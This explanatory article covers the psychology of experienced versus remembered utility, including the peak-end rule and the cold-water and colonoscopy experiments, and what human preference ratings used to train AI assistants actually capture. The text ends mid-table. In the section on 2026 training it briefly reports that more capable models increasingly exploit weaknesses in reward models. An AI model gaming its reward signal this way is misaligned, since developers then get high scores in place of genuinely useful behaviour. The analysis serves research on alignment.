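# Decision utility, experienced utility and remembered utility: what preference ratings of AI responses measure

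## Three meanings of utility and how assistants learn from ratings

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's ratings of the assistants' answers. What a rating measures depends on what it means for something to be good for a person. Economists and psychologists call this goodness utility, but they have used the word in several senses. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) illustrated the difference in *Back to Bentham?* with an imaginary patient who has profound amnesia and two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left shocks him when he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away, so the shock evidently hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it and is indifferent between the toasters. Anyone who recorded only his choices would conclude that the two are equally good for him.

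### What each term means and how researchers measure it

In one sense that conclusion is correct. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome has in a choice, and the patient gives both toasters the same weight. Researchers infer decision utility from people's choices, either directly, by letting them pick between two things, or indirectly, for example by asking what they would pay. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad an outcome feels to the person living through it, and the toasters differ greatly in this respect. People can report experienced utility while it lasts or when they look back on it, and the two kinds of report have separate names.

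*Instant utility* is how good or bad a single moment feels. A person can report it by moving a slider or by answering a question whenever a beeper goes off, and measurements of facial expression can supplement the report. The scale has a natural zero, the moment that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Different stimuli can produce this same neutral feeling, which Kahneman and colleagues compared to the sense of temperature. Someone who keeps one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water will eventually report that both hands feel neither hot nor cold.

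*Remembered utility* is a person's overall evaluation of a past episode. Researchers measure it by asking directly ("Overall, how much discomfort did you experience?") or by observing whether the person later approaches or avoids the same situation. It poorly reflects the total of what the person felt from moment to moment, because it mostly follows the most intense moment and the last ones, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule.

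*Total utility* does add up the moments. It is the value of an episode computed from its instant utility over time, a standard that an analyst calculates and nobody reports. The economist Francis Edgeworth sketched the idea in 1881. He imagined a machine that continuously registers the height of a person's pleasure, and took the area under the resulting curve as the quantity of happiness. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to accept for this to be the right measure. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode must leave its total utility unchanged. Raising the instant utility of any moment must never lower the total. And replacing one part of an episode with a part of higher total utility must raise the total of the whole. They proved that anyone who accepts these three axioms ranks episodes by

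U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is instant utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives a neutral moment the value zero. If differences on the instant scale are meaningful, so that a step from 2 to 3 is as large as a step from 6 to 7, the function v drops out and total utility is simply the area under the curve. Ten minutes at +2 and five minutes at −4 then come to zero, whichever comes first. Nor can extra minutes of pain ever improve the total.

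*Predicted utility* is a belief about how good an outcome will be when it happens. Researchers measure it by asking people in advance, and check it by asking them again at the time. These predictions are often wrong. In two experiments that Kahneman and Snell published in 1992, people repeatedly ate the same ice cream or yogurt, or listened to the same music, for a week, and could not predict how their liking for it would change.

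The shock lowers the patient's instant utility, but he forms no memory of it, so he has no remembered utility to learn from. He therefore predicts an ordinary breakfast, and his decision utility reflects that prediction. People with good memories can also misremember how an episode felt or predict badly how a future one will feel.

None of this requires the view that only pleasure and pain matter. Kahneman and colleagues limited their analysis to situations in which "a separate value judgment" identifies experienced utility as a relevant criterion, and they said that these situations do not cover all human outcomes. The limit matters for assistants because a correct answer about a tax deadline is valuable even if it is dull to read, and a person who rates it highly may be judging its quality without reporting any feeling.

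### How economists came to infer utility from choice

When the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote of utility in 1789, he meant pleasure and pain, which he called the "sovereign masters" of human conduct. Economists kept that usage through the nineteenth century, but their successors gradually came to use the word for the weight of an outcome in decisions, which they inferred from people's choices and then used to explain those choices. They had two standard arguments for leaving feelings out. The first was that nobody can observe or measure another person's pleasure. The second was that doing so is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose whatever brings them, so their choices already contain all the information needed. The new approach also gained a theorem in 1947, when John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey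 a few axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and rational choice amounts to maximizing its expected value.

Kahneman and colleagues rejected both arguments. On measurement, they cited psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. People's reports of how pleasant a sugar solution tastes or how painful a shock feels vary in an orderly way with the stimulus, and the pattern is similar across people. This evidence is strongest for simple sensations, because feelings such as reassurance or interest, which an assistant's answer might produce, have no corresponding physical quantity. On choice, they cited the toaster example and experiments in which people with normal memories chose to repeat the more painful of two experiences. If choices can fail to maximize experienced utility, research is needed to establish whether they maximize it in a given setting.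 The economist Amartya Sen had already objected in 1973, on other grounds, to treating choice and preference as the same thing.

### How a choice becomes a training target

An assistant begins as a language model, trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to be useful, a phase called post-training. For some tasks a program can check whether the model has succeeded, but many requests have no right answer. Nathan Lambert's textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. Neither poem is wrong in the way a mistaken answer about who is president would be, but a reader can still say which is better, even without being able to write a good poem.

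Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such verdicts to train an assistant. The developer has the assistant write two responses to a prompt, and a person reads both and picks one. After collecting many of these choices, the developer uses them to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Training raises that number for the kinds of response people pick and lowers it for the kinds they pass over. The reward model then scores new responses from the assistant in place of people, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely.

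The usual bridge from choices to numbers is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a person picks A over B, rA and rB are the reward model's scores for the two responses to the same prompt, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. When the scores are equal, P is one half. If A scores one point more than B, P is about 73%, and if A scores three points more, P is about 95%. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction. The scores therefore lack the natural zero that total utility needs.

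The developer fits the reward model by adjusting it to give high probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the developer adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over many comparisons. If a person picked A, for example, the penalty is 0.31 if the model scored A one point above the other response and 1.31 if it scored A one point below.

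Like the economists, the developer infers a quantity from choices and then uses it to predict choices, but with a neural network in place of a utility function. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that developers who compress preferences into a single score rely on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify doing so. The reward is therefore a decision utility in its mathematical form. But the amnesic's choices also yield a decision utility, and it doesn't reflect the shock. The usefulness of the reward model's score depends on what people had in mind, or in memory, when they chose.

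A preference rating is any human judgement that developers use to train or test an assistant, whether a choice between two responses, a thumbs-up or a score. Some companies show customers two answers side by side, and public evaluation sites let visitors declare a tie. Anthropic's early research interface had an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no neutral midpoint. According to Lambert, in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons and reduces each one to a chosen and a rejected response, whatever scale the rater saw.

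### Human ratings in the training of 2026

Human feedback was the main ingredient of post-training for the early assistants, but in 2026 it is one of several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names three sources of reward: human feedback, verifiable answers and rubrics. Verifiable answers are mostly in mathematics and coding, where a program can compare the result with a known solution. Rubrics break the quality of a response into explicit criteria, which an AI judge assesses and combines into one number. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (November 2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers or rubrics as "now a standard stage of post-training".

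The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes its training recipes in unusual detail, and they give some idea of how large a part RLHF plays in training. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), training on verifiable rewards is the "primary training stage". A separate RLHF stage follows, to improve instruction-following, robustness and the overall quality of interaction. The larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) learns by imitating specialized teacher models. The report describes eleven of these, for work such as software engineering, search and competitive programming. It mentions RLHF in the training of two, the teacher for chat and the teacher for following instructions and getting facts right.

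Even there, people do not score the responses during training. A reward model built on NVIDIA's own language model reads two candidate responses, reasons about them, and scores each one. It can also judge by written principles, so developers can change its criteria without retraining it. Human judgements come in earlier, through the data. The RLHF data for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), another NVIDIA model, include HelpSteer3, a set of human-annotated responses, and selected votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots. A small number of human choices can therefore influence a large amount of training, and any peculiarities in those choices affect it too. The reward model can add its own errors, and NVIDIA's developers report that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit its weaknesses.

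Written specifications have also taken over part of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes post-training aimed at the values in a document the company calls Claude's constitution. It also reports that Anthropic still pays workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but gives no figure for how much their preference choices count. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026), two of whose four authors were at Anthropic, says that human feedback "continues to play a central role", even though training had moved well beyond human feedback alone.

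The exact share cannot be determined, because few developers release their preference data or explain how they collected them. Lambert calls this the most opaque part of post-training. The public recipes show that ratings matter least for checkable tasks and most for tone, clarity, helpfulness and the general feel of a conversation. A person's feelings, memories and forecasts are most likely to differ on these qualities.

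Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to accept a job offer. Response A is warm and encouraging, while response B lists three clauses in the contract that need checking. A rater, who judges responses on request and often for pay, picks A. The rater may have found A more pleasant to read, or had a better impression of it after finishing both. They may instead have guessed that A would serve the applicant better, or applied the company's written instructions for raters without feeling anything either way. The applicant is a user, someone who came to the assistant with a need of their own. They might also have picked A that evening, then wished for B a month into the job. In every case the reward model receives the same entry, that A is better, so the developer can't tell from the entry alone which kind of utility it records, or whose.

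## The cold-water and colonoscopy experiments

The amnesic patient with two toasters is invented, and his trouble comes from forgetting everything. In the 1990s Kahneman and several collaborators looked for a similar gap in people with normal memories. They recorded how people felt from moment to moment, asked them afterwards to judge the whole episode, and sometimes let them choose which episode to repeat. This gave them instant, remembered and decision utility for the same event, so they could compare the three.

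### Film clips and the peak-end rule

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students twelve short, plotless films. Six were pleasant, such as one of penguins diving off a glacier, and six were unpleasant, such as a medical film of an amputation. Each film came in two versions, one about three times as long as the other, and each student saw the long version of half the films and the short version of the rest. While watching, the students moved a sliding knob to show how good or bad they felt, and a computer recorded its position every second. After each film, they marked a line to show how much pleasure or displeasure they had felt overall.

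The students rated the short pleasant films 49.7 out of 100 on average and the versions three times as long 52.9, a difference that chance could explain. If they had been adding up pleasant moments, the longer versions should have scored far higher. They rated the longer versions of two films, a puppy playing with a flower and waves breaking on a beach, lower than the short ones, although on average their feelings stayed positive until nearly the end. The longer unpleasant films got worse ratings than the short ones, 65 against 55. But according to the knob readings, the students also felt worse as those films went on, so their ratings could reflect how bad they felt rather than how long it lasted.

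To separate the two, Fredrickson and Kahneman calculated how closely each student's overall ratings followed the feelings recorded during the films. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. A combination of the most extreme reading and the average reading over the last ten seconds correlated .78 with the ratings of pleasant films (Kahneman's 1997 article gives .77) and .69 with the ratings of unpleasant ones. With those two readings held constant, the correlation between a film's length and its rating was .06 for pleasant films and −.02 for unpleasant ones.

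Under the exact peak-end rule, remembered utility is close to the average of how a person felt at the most intense moment and in the last moments. *Duration neglect* is the finding that an episode's length has little effect on how people remember it, apart from any effect on how they feel at the time. The film data support duration neglect better than the exact formula. For unpleasant films, the peak alone correlated .76 with the ratings, higher than the correlation for peak and end together. The students usually felt worst near the end of those films, so their peak and end readings were almost the same.

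In a second experiment, 96 other students ranked the films to help choose clips for a future videotape. The 1997 article says that length had no effect on these rankings, but the original figures show a small one. Students who knew about the ranking task in advance placed the long unpleasant films about one position worse than the short ones, out of eight. Students who learned of it only afterwards, and so ranked from memory, placed them half a position worse.

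Fredrickson and Kahneman explained this with an image from Milan Kundera's novel *Immortality*, that memory takes photographs rather than making films. Unlike a film, a handful of photographs has no running time. On this view, people judge an episode by a few remembered moments, and the last moment carries extra weight only if they regard it as the end. Fredrickson had tested that in 1991 by having pairs of new acquaintances talk for several hours. When people believed the meeting was over, their judgments of the whole relationship corresponded strongly to how they had felt in the final conversation. This correspondence disappeared among people who expected to meet again another day.

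### Remembering a colonoscopy

Donald Redelmeier, a physician in Toronto, and Kahneman studied the same pattern in patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The patients reported their discomfort every 60 seconds and later rated "the total amount of pain experienced" on a ten-point scale. The procedures lasted 23 minutes on average but varied widely. Kahneman and colleagues reported in 1997 that the average of peak and final discomfort correlated .67 with the patients' ratings, while the length of the procedure correlated only .03, so patients who had longer procedures did not, on the whole, remember them as worse.

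The physicians also neglected duration. Their ratings of each patient's overall discomfort correlated .67 with the patient's own, but their answers about whether they should have used more anesthetic barely correlated with how long the procedure had taken (.05). For 53 patients, an observer estimated the discomfort every minute in place of the patient, and the peak-end average of those estimates still predicted the patients' later ratings (.71). Watching someone else's experience therefore does not prevent duration neglect, which is relevant to raters who judge an AI response on behalf of the person who needs it.

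These correlations don't show whether a gentler ending causes a better memory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested this in a randomized trial with 682 patients (*Memories of colonoscopy*, 2003). Once the tube had reached its furthest point, the staff opened a sealed envelope that assigned the patient to the usual procedure or a longer one. In the longer version, the physician let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable but usually less painful than what came before. Nobody told the patients which version they were having.

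The patients with the extra interval reported less pain in the final three minutes than those who had the usual procedure, 1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale. Peak pain was practically the same in both groups. Afterwards, the patients with the extra interval rated their total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9 in the other group. They also ranked the procedure as less unpleasant in a list of experiences such as a visit to the dentist, and 8% put it last, compared with 14% of the others. Because patients were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the difference in remembered discomfort, about a tenth, to the milder ending.

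Redelmeier and colleagues also tested whether a better memory of the procedure made patients more likely to return. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group had another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. After adjustment for earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the examination and its results, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, but the data were compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2% to 96%. The trial is therefore good evidence about memory but weak evidence about later behavior. Patients who remembered colonoscopy more favorably did return more often, with 64% of those who ranked it best in the list returning, compared with 45% of those who ranked it worst.

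### Choosing more pain

In these studies each patient had one procedure, so nobody chose between a longer and a shorter one after trying both. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) gave people that choice using cold water. They asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the student kept one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then left it in for 30 more seconds while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant but, for most students, distinctly less so. Half the students had the long trial first, and a seven-minute task followed each trial.

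Throughout both trials, the students turned a dial to show their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14. They expected a third trial, and the experimenter let them choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 students (69%) chose the long trial, which none of them would have chosen if they had been minimizing their pain.

For 21 of the students, discomfort fell by two points or more during the extra half minute. Their average reading was 8.5 at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90 seconds. If their pain held steady at 8.5 through the first minute of both trials and then fell evenly to 4.4 in the long one, it averaged 6.45 over the extra 30 seconds, which adds about 190 to the long trial's total pain.

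| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Pain at the end | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Peak-end average | 8.5 | 6.45 |
| Total pain (points × seconds) | 510 | about 700 |

The assumption of steady pain probably makes both totals too high, since cold water takes time to hurt. This doesn't affect the comparison, because the first minute was the same in both trials and the long one then added more pain. The long trial is worse by more than a third in total utility but better by about a quarter on the peak-end average, and 17 of these 21 students chose it. For the other eleven, the warmer water brought little or no relief, so their peak-end averages were nearly the same in both trials. Six of them chose the short trial and five chose the long one.

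After choosing, the students compared the trials on several scales. Most said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, and on average they wrongly rated it as less cold at its worst moment. On average they knew that it had lasted longer, but they made little use of this when choosing. Their choices correlated .80 with their judgments of overall discomfort and only .16 with their judgments of length. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

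The dial might have drawn attention to the worst and last moments, so Kahneman and colleagues repeated the experiment with 37 new participants and no dial. Twenty-four of them (65%) chose the long trial. Kahneman and Charles Schreiber later got the same result with unpleasant noise. When choosing which sound to hear again, people preferred ten seconds at 78 decibels followed by four seconds at 66 to the ten seconds alone. The preference persisted through ten decisions, so practice did not correct it.

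In these experiments, decision utility agreed with remembered utility and conflicted with total utility. Kahneman and colleagues expected this to be common, because people can learn only from what they remember of an experience. Even a careful choice between two past episodes would then reflect any distortion in the memories.

### Why the longer trial is worse

Calling the students' choice a mistake requires a standard, such as total utility. Kahneman and colleagues needed only the two weaker of its three axioms to rule out a preference for the long trial. Adding 30 neutral seconds to the short trial leaves its total utility unchanged. Replacing the neutral feeling with pain in each of those seconds cannot raise the total. The result is the long trial, so its total utility cannot be higher than that of the short one. Kahneman and colleagues called this principle time monotonicity. It does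 not depend on how many seconds of mild pain equal one second of severe pain.

They needed the third axiom, that a better part makes a better whole, to get from this principle to an integral. It implies that the ranking of two ways of spending the afternoon does not depend on how the morning felt. If an episode is divided into equal stretches, a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman (1968) then implies that total utility can be written as a sum with one term for each stretch. Since adding neutral time before or after a stretch makes no difference, the same formula must apply to every stretch. As the stretches get shorter, the sum approaches the integral.

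Fredrickson and Kahneman's example of a patient who has a painful injection every day leads to the same idea. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth, then overall suffering is a sum. Averaging the pain would instead imply that adding two slightly milder injections at the end makes the whole course of treatment better.

Kahneman and colleagues applied the third axiom only to feelings, and acknowledged that it would be unreasonable for activities. Whether a strenuous walk is better than reading a book in the afternoon may well depend on whether one played tennis that morning. Tiredness from tennis makes the walk less pleasant, but a moment-by-moment record of the walk already includes that effect. The theory therefore depends on the record capturing everything relevant about how each moment feels.

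If it does, neither the order of the moments nor the date of the episode affects total utility, though some philosophers dispute the claim about order. Length always counts, so an episode with five minutes of pleasure and an hour of discomfort is good on balance only if the pleasure is more than twelve times as intense as the discomfort, on a scale where such ratios make sense. Someone who neglects duration may remember the same episode fondly. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that this helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

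The interviews gave no sign that the long trial had a benefit the dial missed, such as a pleasant feeling afterward, that might have made it the better choice. Nobody described the last half minute as enjoyable, everyone took his hand out as soon as he could, and relief was stronger after the short trial. Nobody said he had accepted extra pain to get a nicer memory.

### Descriptions side by side and one at a time

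The students in the cold-water experiment chose between two trials from memory, and people choose differently when they compare descriptions. In unpublished experiments that Kahneman and colleagues mention in the 1997 article, people saw the profiles of a long and a short trial together and almost always chose the short one. Seeing both profiles makes it easy to see that the long trial contains everything in the short one plus more discomfort.

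When people judge such descriptions one at a time, they follow the peak-end rule again. In an experiment by Carol Varey and Kahneman (1992), people read series of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly given every five minutes, for example while listening to loud drilling. They then judged how bad each episode was overall. They considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the longer series only adds five more minutes of discomfort. The added rating lowers the peak-end average from 8 to 6 but raises the sum from 15 to 19. Across all the episodes, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgments, and duration added another 3%.

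Participants in this experiment didn't have to remember any pain, and they could tell how long each episode lasted from the number of ratings. So faulty memory can't fully explain duration neglect. Part of it comes from how people evaluate something on its own. Direct comparison helps by making a neglected feature noticeable, but only if people can see that feature. The cold-water participants also compared two experiences, but this didn't help them because they compared their overall impressions of each.

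This distinction matters for preference ratings because a rater who sees two complete answers can notice that one contains everything in the other plus a useless paragraph, while a user who scores a single conversation has nothing to compare it with. However, the experiments concern pain, and the evidence for side-by-side choices is one sentence about unpublished work, without figures. It gives a reason to expect the two kinds of rating to differ, but doesn't show by how much.

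Kahneman and colleagues pointed out in 1993 that the contrast also creates a problem for doctors. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve their memory of a procedure. Yet patients who have been through both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one, and people usually consider a choice based on experience better informed than one based on a description. Kahneman and colleagues doubted that the question of which preference a doctor should follow has a simple answer.

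### How well the findings hold up

The largest check on the peak-end rule is *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that combined 174 results. It found an average correlation of .58 between the peak-end measure and people's later evaluations, with a 95% confidence interval from .49 to .66. That corresponds to about a third of the variation in evaluations, far below the 94% for described episodes. The effect of duration was "essentially nil". Peak and end predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend did.

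The best reason to doubt the exact formula comes from the same meta-analysis, in which Alaybek and colleagues found that the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as peak and end did. In the colonoscopy trial, Redelmeier and colleagues also found that average pain correlated more strongly with patients' ratings (.56) than peak pain (.44) or final pain (.33) did separately. In the film experiment, however, the average added nothing to the predictions from the peak and end readings. Episodes with a bad peak and a bad end usually have a bad average too, so it is hard to tell these accounts apart from correlations alone.

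Plain averaging could also explain the preference for the long cold-water trial. If pain was steady during the first minute, adding the milder half minute lowers average pain from 8.5 to about 7.8. But if pain climbed evenly from zero to 8.5 during that minute, the extra half minute raises the average from about 4.3 to 5.0, and the preference counts against plain averaging. The randomized trial is better evidence that endings matter, because it changed the ending without changing the peak, though the milder ending also slightly lowered average pain. On all these accounts, people do not add up their feelings over time. For anyone who wants ratings to reflect total utility, that matters more than which formula is right.

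Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein accepted that people remember selected moments, but questioned how often they neglect duration and whether it is a mistake. They and Kahneman set out their positions in Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*. One issue was how participants understood the questions. If a friend asks how painful your colonoscopy was, you would normally describe the worst moment. All three accepted that some participants may have understood a question about "total pain" in this way. Ariely and Loewenstein thought this seriously weakened the evidence from ratings. Kahneman replied that duration had no more effect when people ranked films or chose between medical tests than it had on ratings. However, peak and end explained less than 4% of the variation in the choices between medical tests.

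Ariely and Loewenstein also pointed out that most patients in the first colonoscopy study had received sedatives or painkillers, which can distort the sense of time. Kahneman answered that the patients had still reported severe pain and that a prompt every minute would have kept them aware of time. In the later randomized trial, the length of the procedure correlated only .01 with ratings of discomfort among patients who received no anesthetic, which supports Kahneman's reply.

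The hardest disagreement was about which experiments resemble ordinary life. Ariely and Loewenstein had found strong effects of duration when each participant went through painful episodes of many different lengths, even though they judged some of them one at a time. Kahneman thought that so much variation leads people to think length matters, whereas in daily life they usually experience events in isolation. Ariely and Loewenstein replied that people constantly trade time against other things, for example when they pick a route home. All three agreed that people use duration when something draws their attention to it, and that the cold-water choices do not prove duration neglect by themselves, since someone could give the extra time some weight and still care more about the better ending.

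Forgetting how long an experience lasted can also be sensible. According to Ariely and Loewenstein, it leads to bad choices only if people don't know how long the next experience will last, cannot control its length, and could have predicted it from the length of the last one. They asked four experts, whose answers suggested that the length of one colonoscopy does not predict the length of the same patient's next one. If so, a patient who ignores how long the last colonoscopy took when deciding whether to return is not making a mistake.

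Kahneman and colleagues warned that their experiments covered a narrow range of situations. The episodes were short, the participants were passive, and no episode mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. In the 1993 report they said that duration may well matter when an episode is much longer or shorter than expected, and that the opening moments sometimes dominate a memory. A conversation with an assistant can last an hour, the user steers it, and it may contain both a useful answer and an irritating mistake. The peak-end rule is therefore a hypothesis about such conversations, and researchers have to test it directly on software sessions.

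Their other main conclusion, that choices follow memory, has some support outside these limits. Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, followed 41 students through holidays averaging eight days. The students predicted how they would feel, answered questions on a handheld computer that beeped seven times a day, and later recalled the holiday. Five weeks after it ended, they said whether they would take the same trip again. With the other measures held constant, only the remembered experience directly predicted their answers. The feelings recorded during the holiday mattered through their influence on memory, although they came from dozens of reports and were the more reliable measure.

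Students remembered both more pleasant and more unpleasant emotion than they had reported during the holiday, and they had also predicted more of both. Wirtz and colleagues suspected that people leave out the uneventful stretches when they imagine or recall a holiday. The students' predictions also influenced their memories, even after accounting for what they had felt on the trip, so a person who expects to enjoy something may later remember enjoying it more than they did. The sample was small, and the students only stated a wish and did not have to book anything.

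## A paid rater compares two answers side by side

Unlike the students in the cold-water and spring-break studies, who judged episodes they had lived through, a paid rater judges answers to someone else's question before anyone has acted on them.

### What the rater sees and does

Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* reports that companies and their data vendors agree on detailed instructions for raters, which people outside the company normally don't see. Lambert has published a short set of his own, *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023). The rater reads a prompt and two chatbot responses, then moves a slider between 1 (A is much better) and 8 (B is much better) to show which is more helpful, meaning "whatever answer you personally find more useful". A rater who thinks the two are equally good must still pick 4 (a slight preference for A) or 5 (a slight preference for B).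 If the topic is unfamiliar, the rater does some light research or skips the task. Raters also watch for unfinished sentences and for responses that promise to do something without doing it. The instructions set no time limit and don't mention what happened to the person who wrote the prompt.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the much larger operation that produced NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions judged about 40,000 pairs of responses. The prompts came from public collections of chatbot conversations, and NVIDIA had other models write new responses to them. Raters chose one of six grades, ranging from the first response being "much better" to the second being "much better", or declared that neither response was valid. They justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. They could search the internet but not consult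 a language model, and those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree.

Three to five people judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three were more than two steps apart, and otherwise averaged them. Agreement in the finished data is high, at .89 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which they attribute partly to the filtering.

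The average HelpSteer3 task contains about 6,000 characters of conversation and responses, which take roughly four minutes to read. Some raters have far less time. For *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers testing a model paid one cent per comparison to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A worker who spent seven seconds on each comparison would earn about $5 an hour.

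### What the choice could record

Any choice yields a decision utility in the formal sense, but a rater gives up nothing by picking A and receives neither answer. The rater's own stake is the pay and the chance of further work. Under Lambert's wording, raters imagine themselves as the user, so their choices are hypothetical. In HelpSteer3, the real users were no longer waiting for an answer, because NVIDIA began the annotation in August 2024, at least four months after people had written the prompts.

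A rater's only experience of the answers is reading them. A charming or tedious paragraph changes the rater's instant utility, which can affect the choice. By the end of the second answer, the rater also has an overall impression of the first, which is a small remembered utility. Both texts are still on the screen, so the rater, unlike the cold-water students, can check that impression. Neither utility includes the effects of using the answer, since a rater who compares answers about a medicine, for example, does not take it.

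A conscientious rater might therefore try to judge which answer would serve the user better. This is predicted utility, a forecast of another person's outcome, and it is probably the closest to what the developer wants. Its accuracy depends on how much the rater knows about the subject and the user, whose circumstances are often missing from the prompt.

Raters may also judge answers by a standard rather than by benefit. The data vendor Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* tell raters to rank outputs by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, "in that order", and to explain the ranking in writing. These raters write their own prompts on assigned topics, so the task that the output should help with exists only because of the job. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* gave each worker an imaginary user's preferences as a pair of numbers, for example 0.7071 for helpfulness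 and 0.7071 for verbosity, and asked which answer fitted those preferences better. A worker who hates long answers should still have picked one if it was the better fit for the imaginary user.

The instructions make some of these interpretations more plausible than others. Lambert's rater, who picks the answer they would like to get back, is making a hypothetical choice. NVIDIA's raters are closer to judging quality, since they have to justify their choices and, for code, check that the program has enough comments. Discarding pairs on which raters disagree also makes more sense for judgments of quality than for preferences, because two people with different tastes can both be right. But the instructions don't show what raters actually do, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow them or their own values.

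### Answers that people make up on the spot

All of these interpretations assume that the rater has a view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often do not. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly unrelated answers, as if they had no opinion and had replied to be cooperative. He called such answers non-attitudes. They also draw on later findings by psychologists that people construct preferences when asked for them, out of whatever considerations come to mind, so someone may choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

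To look for this in rating data, Ghafouri and colleagues needed cases where one person had judged nearly the same thing twice. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain any, so the researchers used PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is on the same scale. They used a language model to find prompts with similar meanings and called a pair of scores inconsistent if the two differed by 15 points or more. 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent.

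Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt and response were identical each time. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person saw the chatbot answer "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, because the content gave people little to have a preference about, and another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a person gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that reply as either balanced or evasive.

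PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls at 100 and an equivalent request with different technical phrasing at 0. Across the three pairs, 17% of the repeated judgments differed by more than 30 points, and 71% differed by no more than 15.

People with more consistent scores also rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is a bias toward leniency, which would not average out over many raters. But someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so severe raters could appear more consistent even if they were no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open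 whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

This is good evidence that individual scores are unstable, but weaker evidence about side-by-side choices. A person whose scores for a greeting vary between 10 and 100 might still pick that greeting over a rude one every time. The 25 non-attitudes are also a share of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, but they worry more about questions of value, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or gives appropriate emotional support. They suggest that raters may read the same instruction differently on these questions, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another comforting. Each rater could be consistent, so asking them twice would not reveal the difference.

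Long sessions may add to the instability. Lambert points out that preferences can shift as a person labels many examples in a row, although developers treat the judgments as independent.

### What the fitted score measures

Suppose that every rater does have a stable view. The reward model still has to turn their choices into numbers, and the Bradley-Terry formula determines what those numbers mean. Turned around, it gives the difference between two scores as

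rA − rB = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of raters who pick A and ln is the natural logarithm. Imagine two improvements to an assistant. One makes the formatting of an answer tidier, and 90% of raters prefer the tidier version. The other corrects a drug dose, and 60% prefer the corrected version, because many of them don't notice the error.

| Improvement | Raters who prefer it | Odds | Reward gap |
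|---|---|---|---|
| Tidier formatting | 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.20 |
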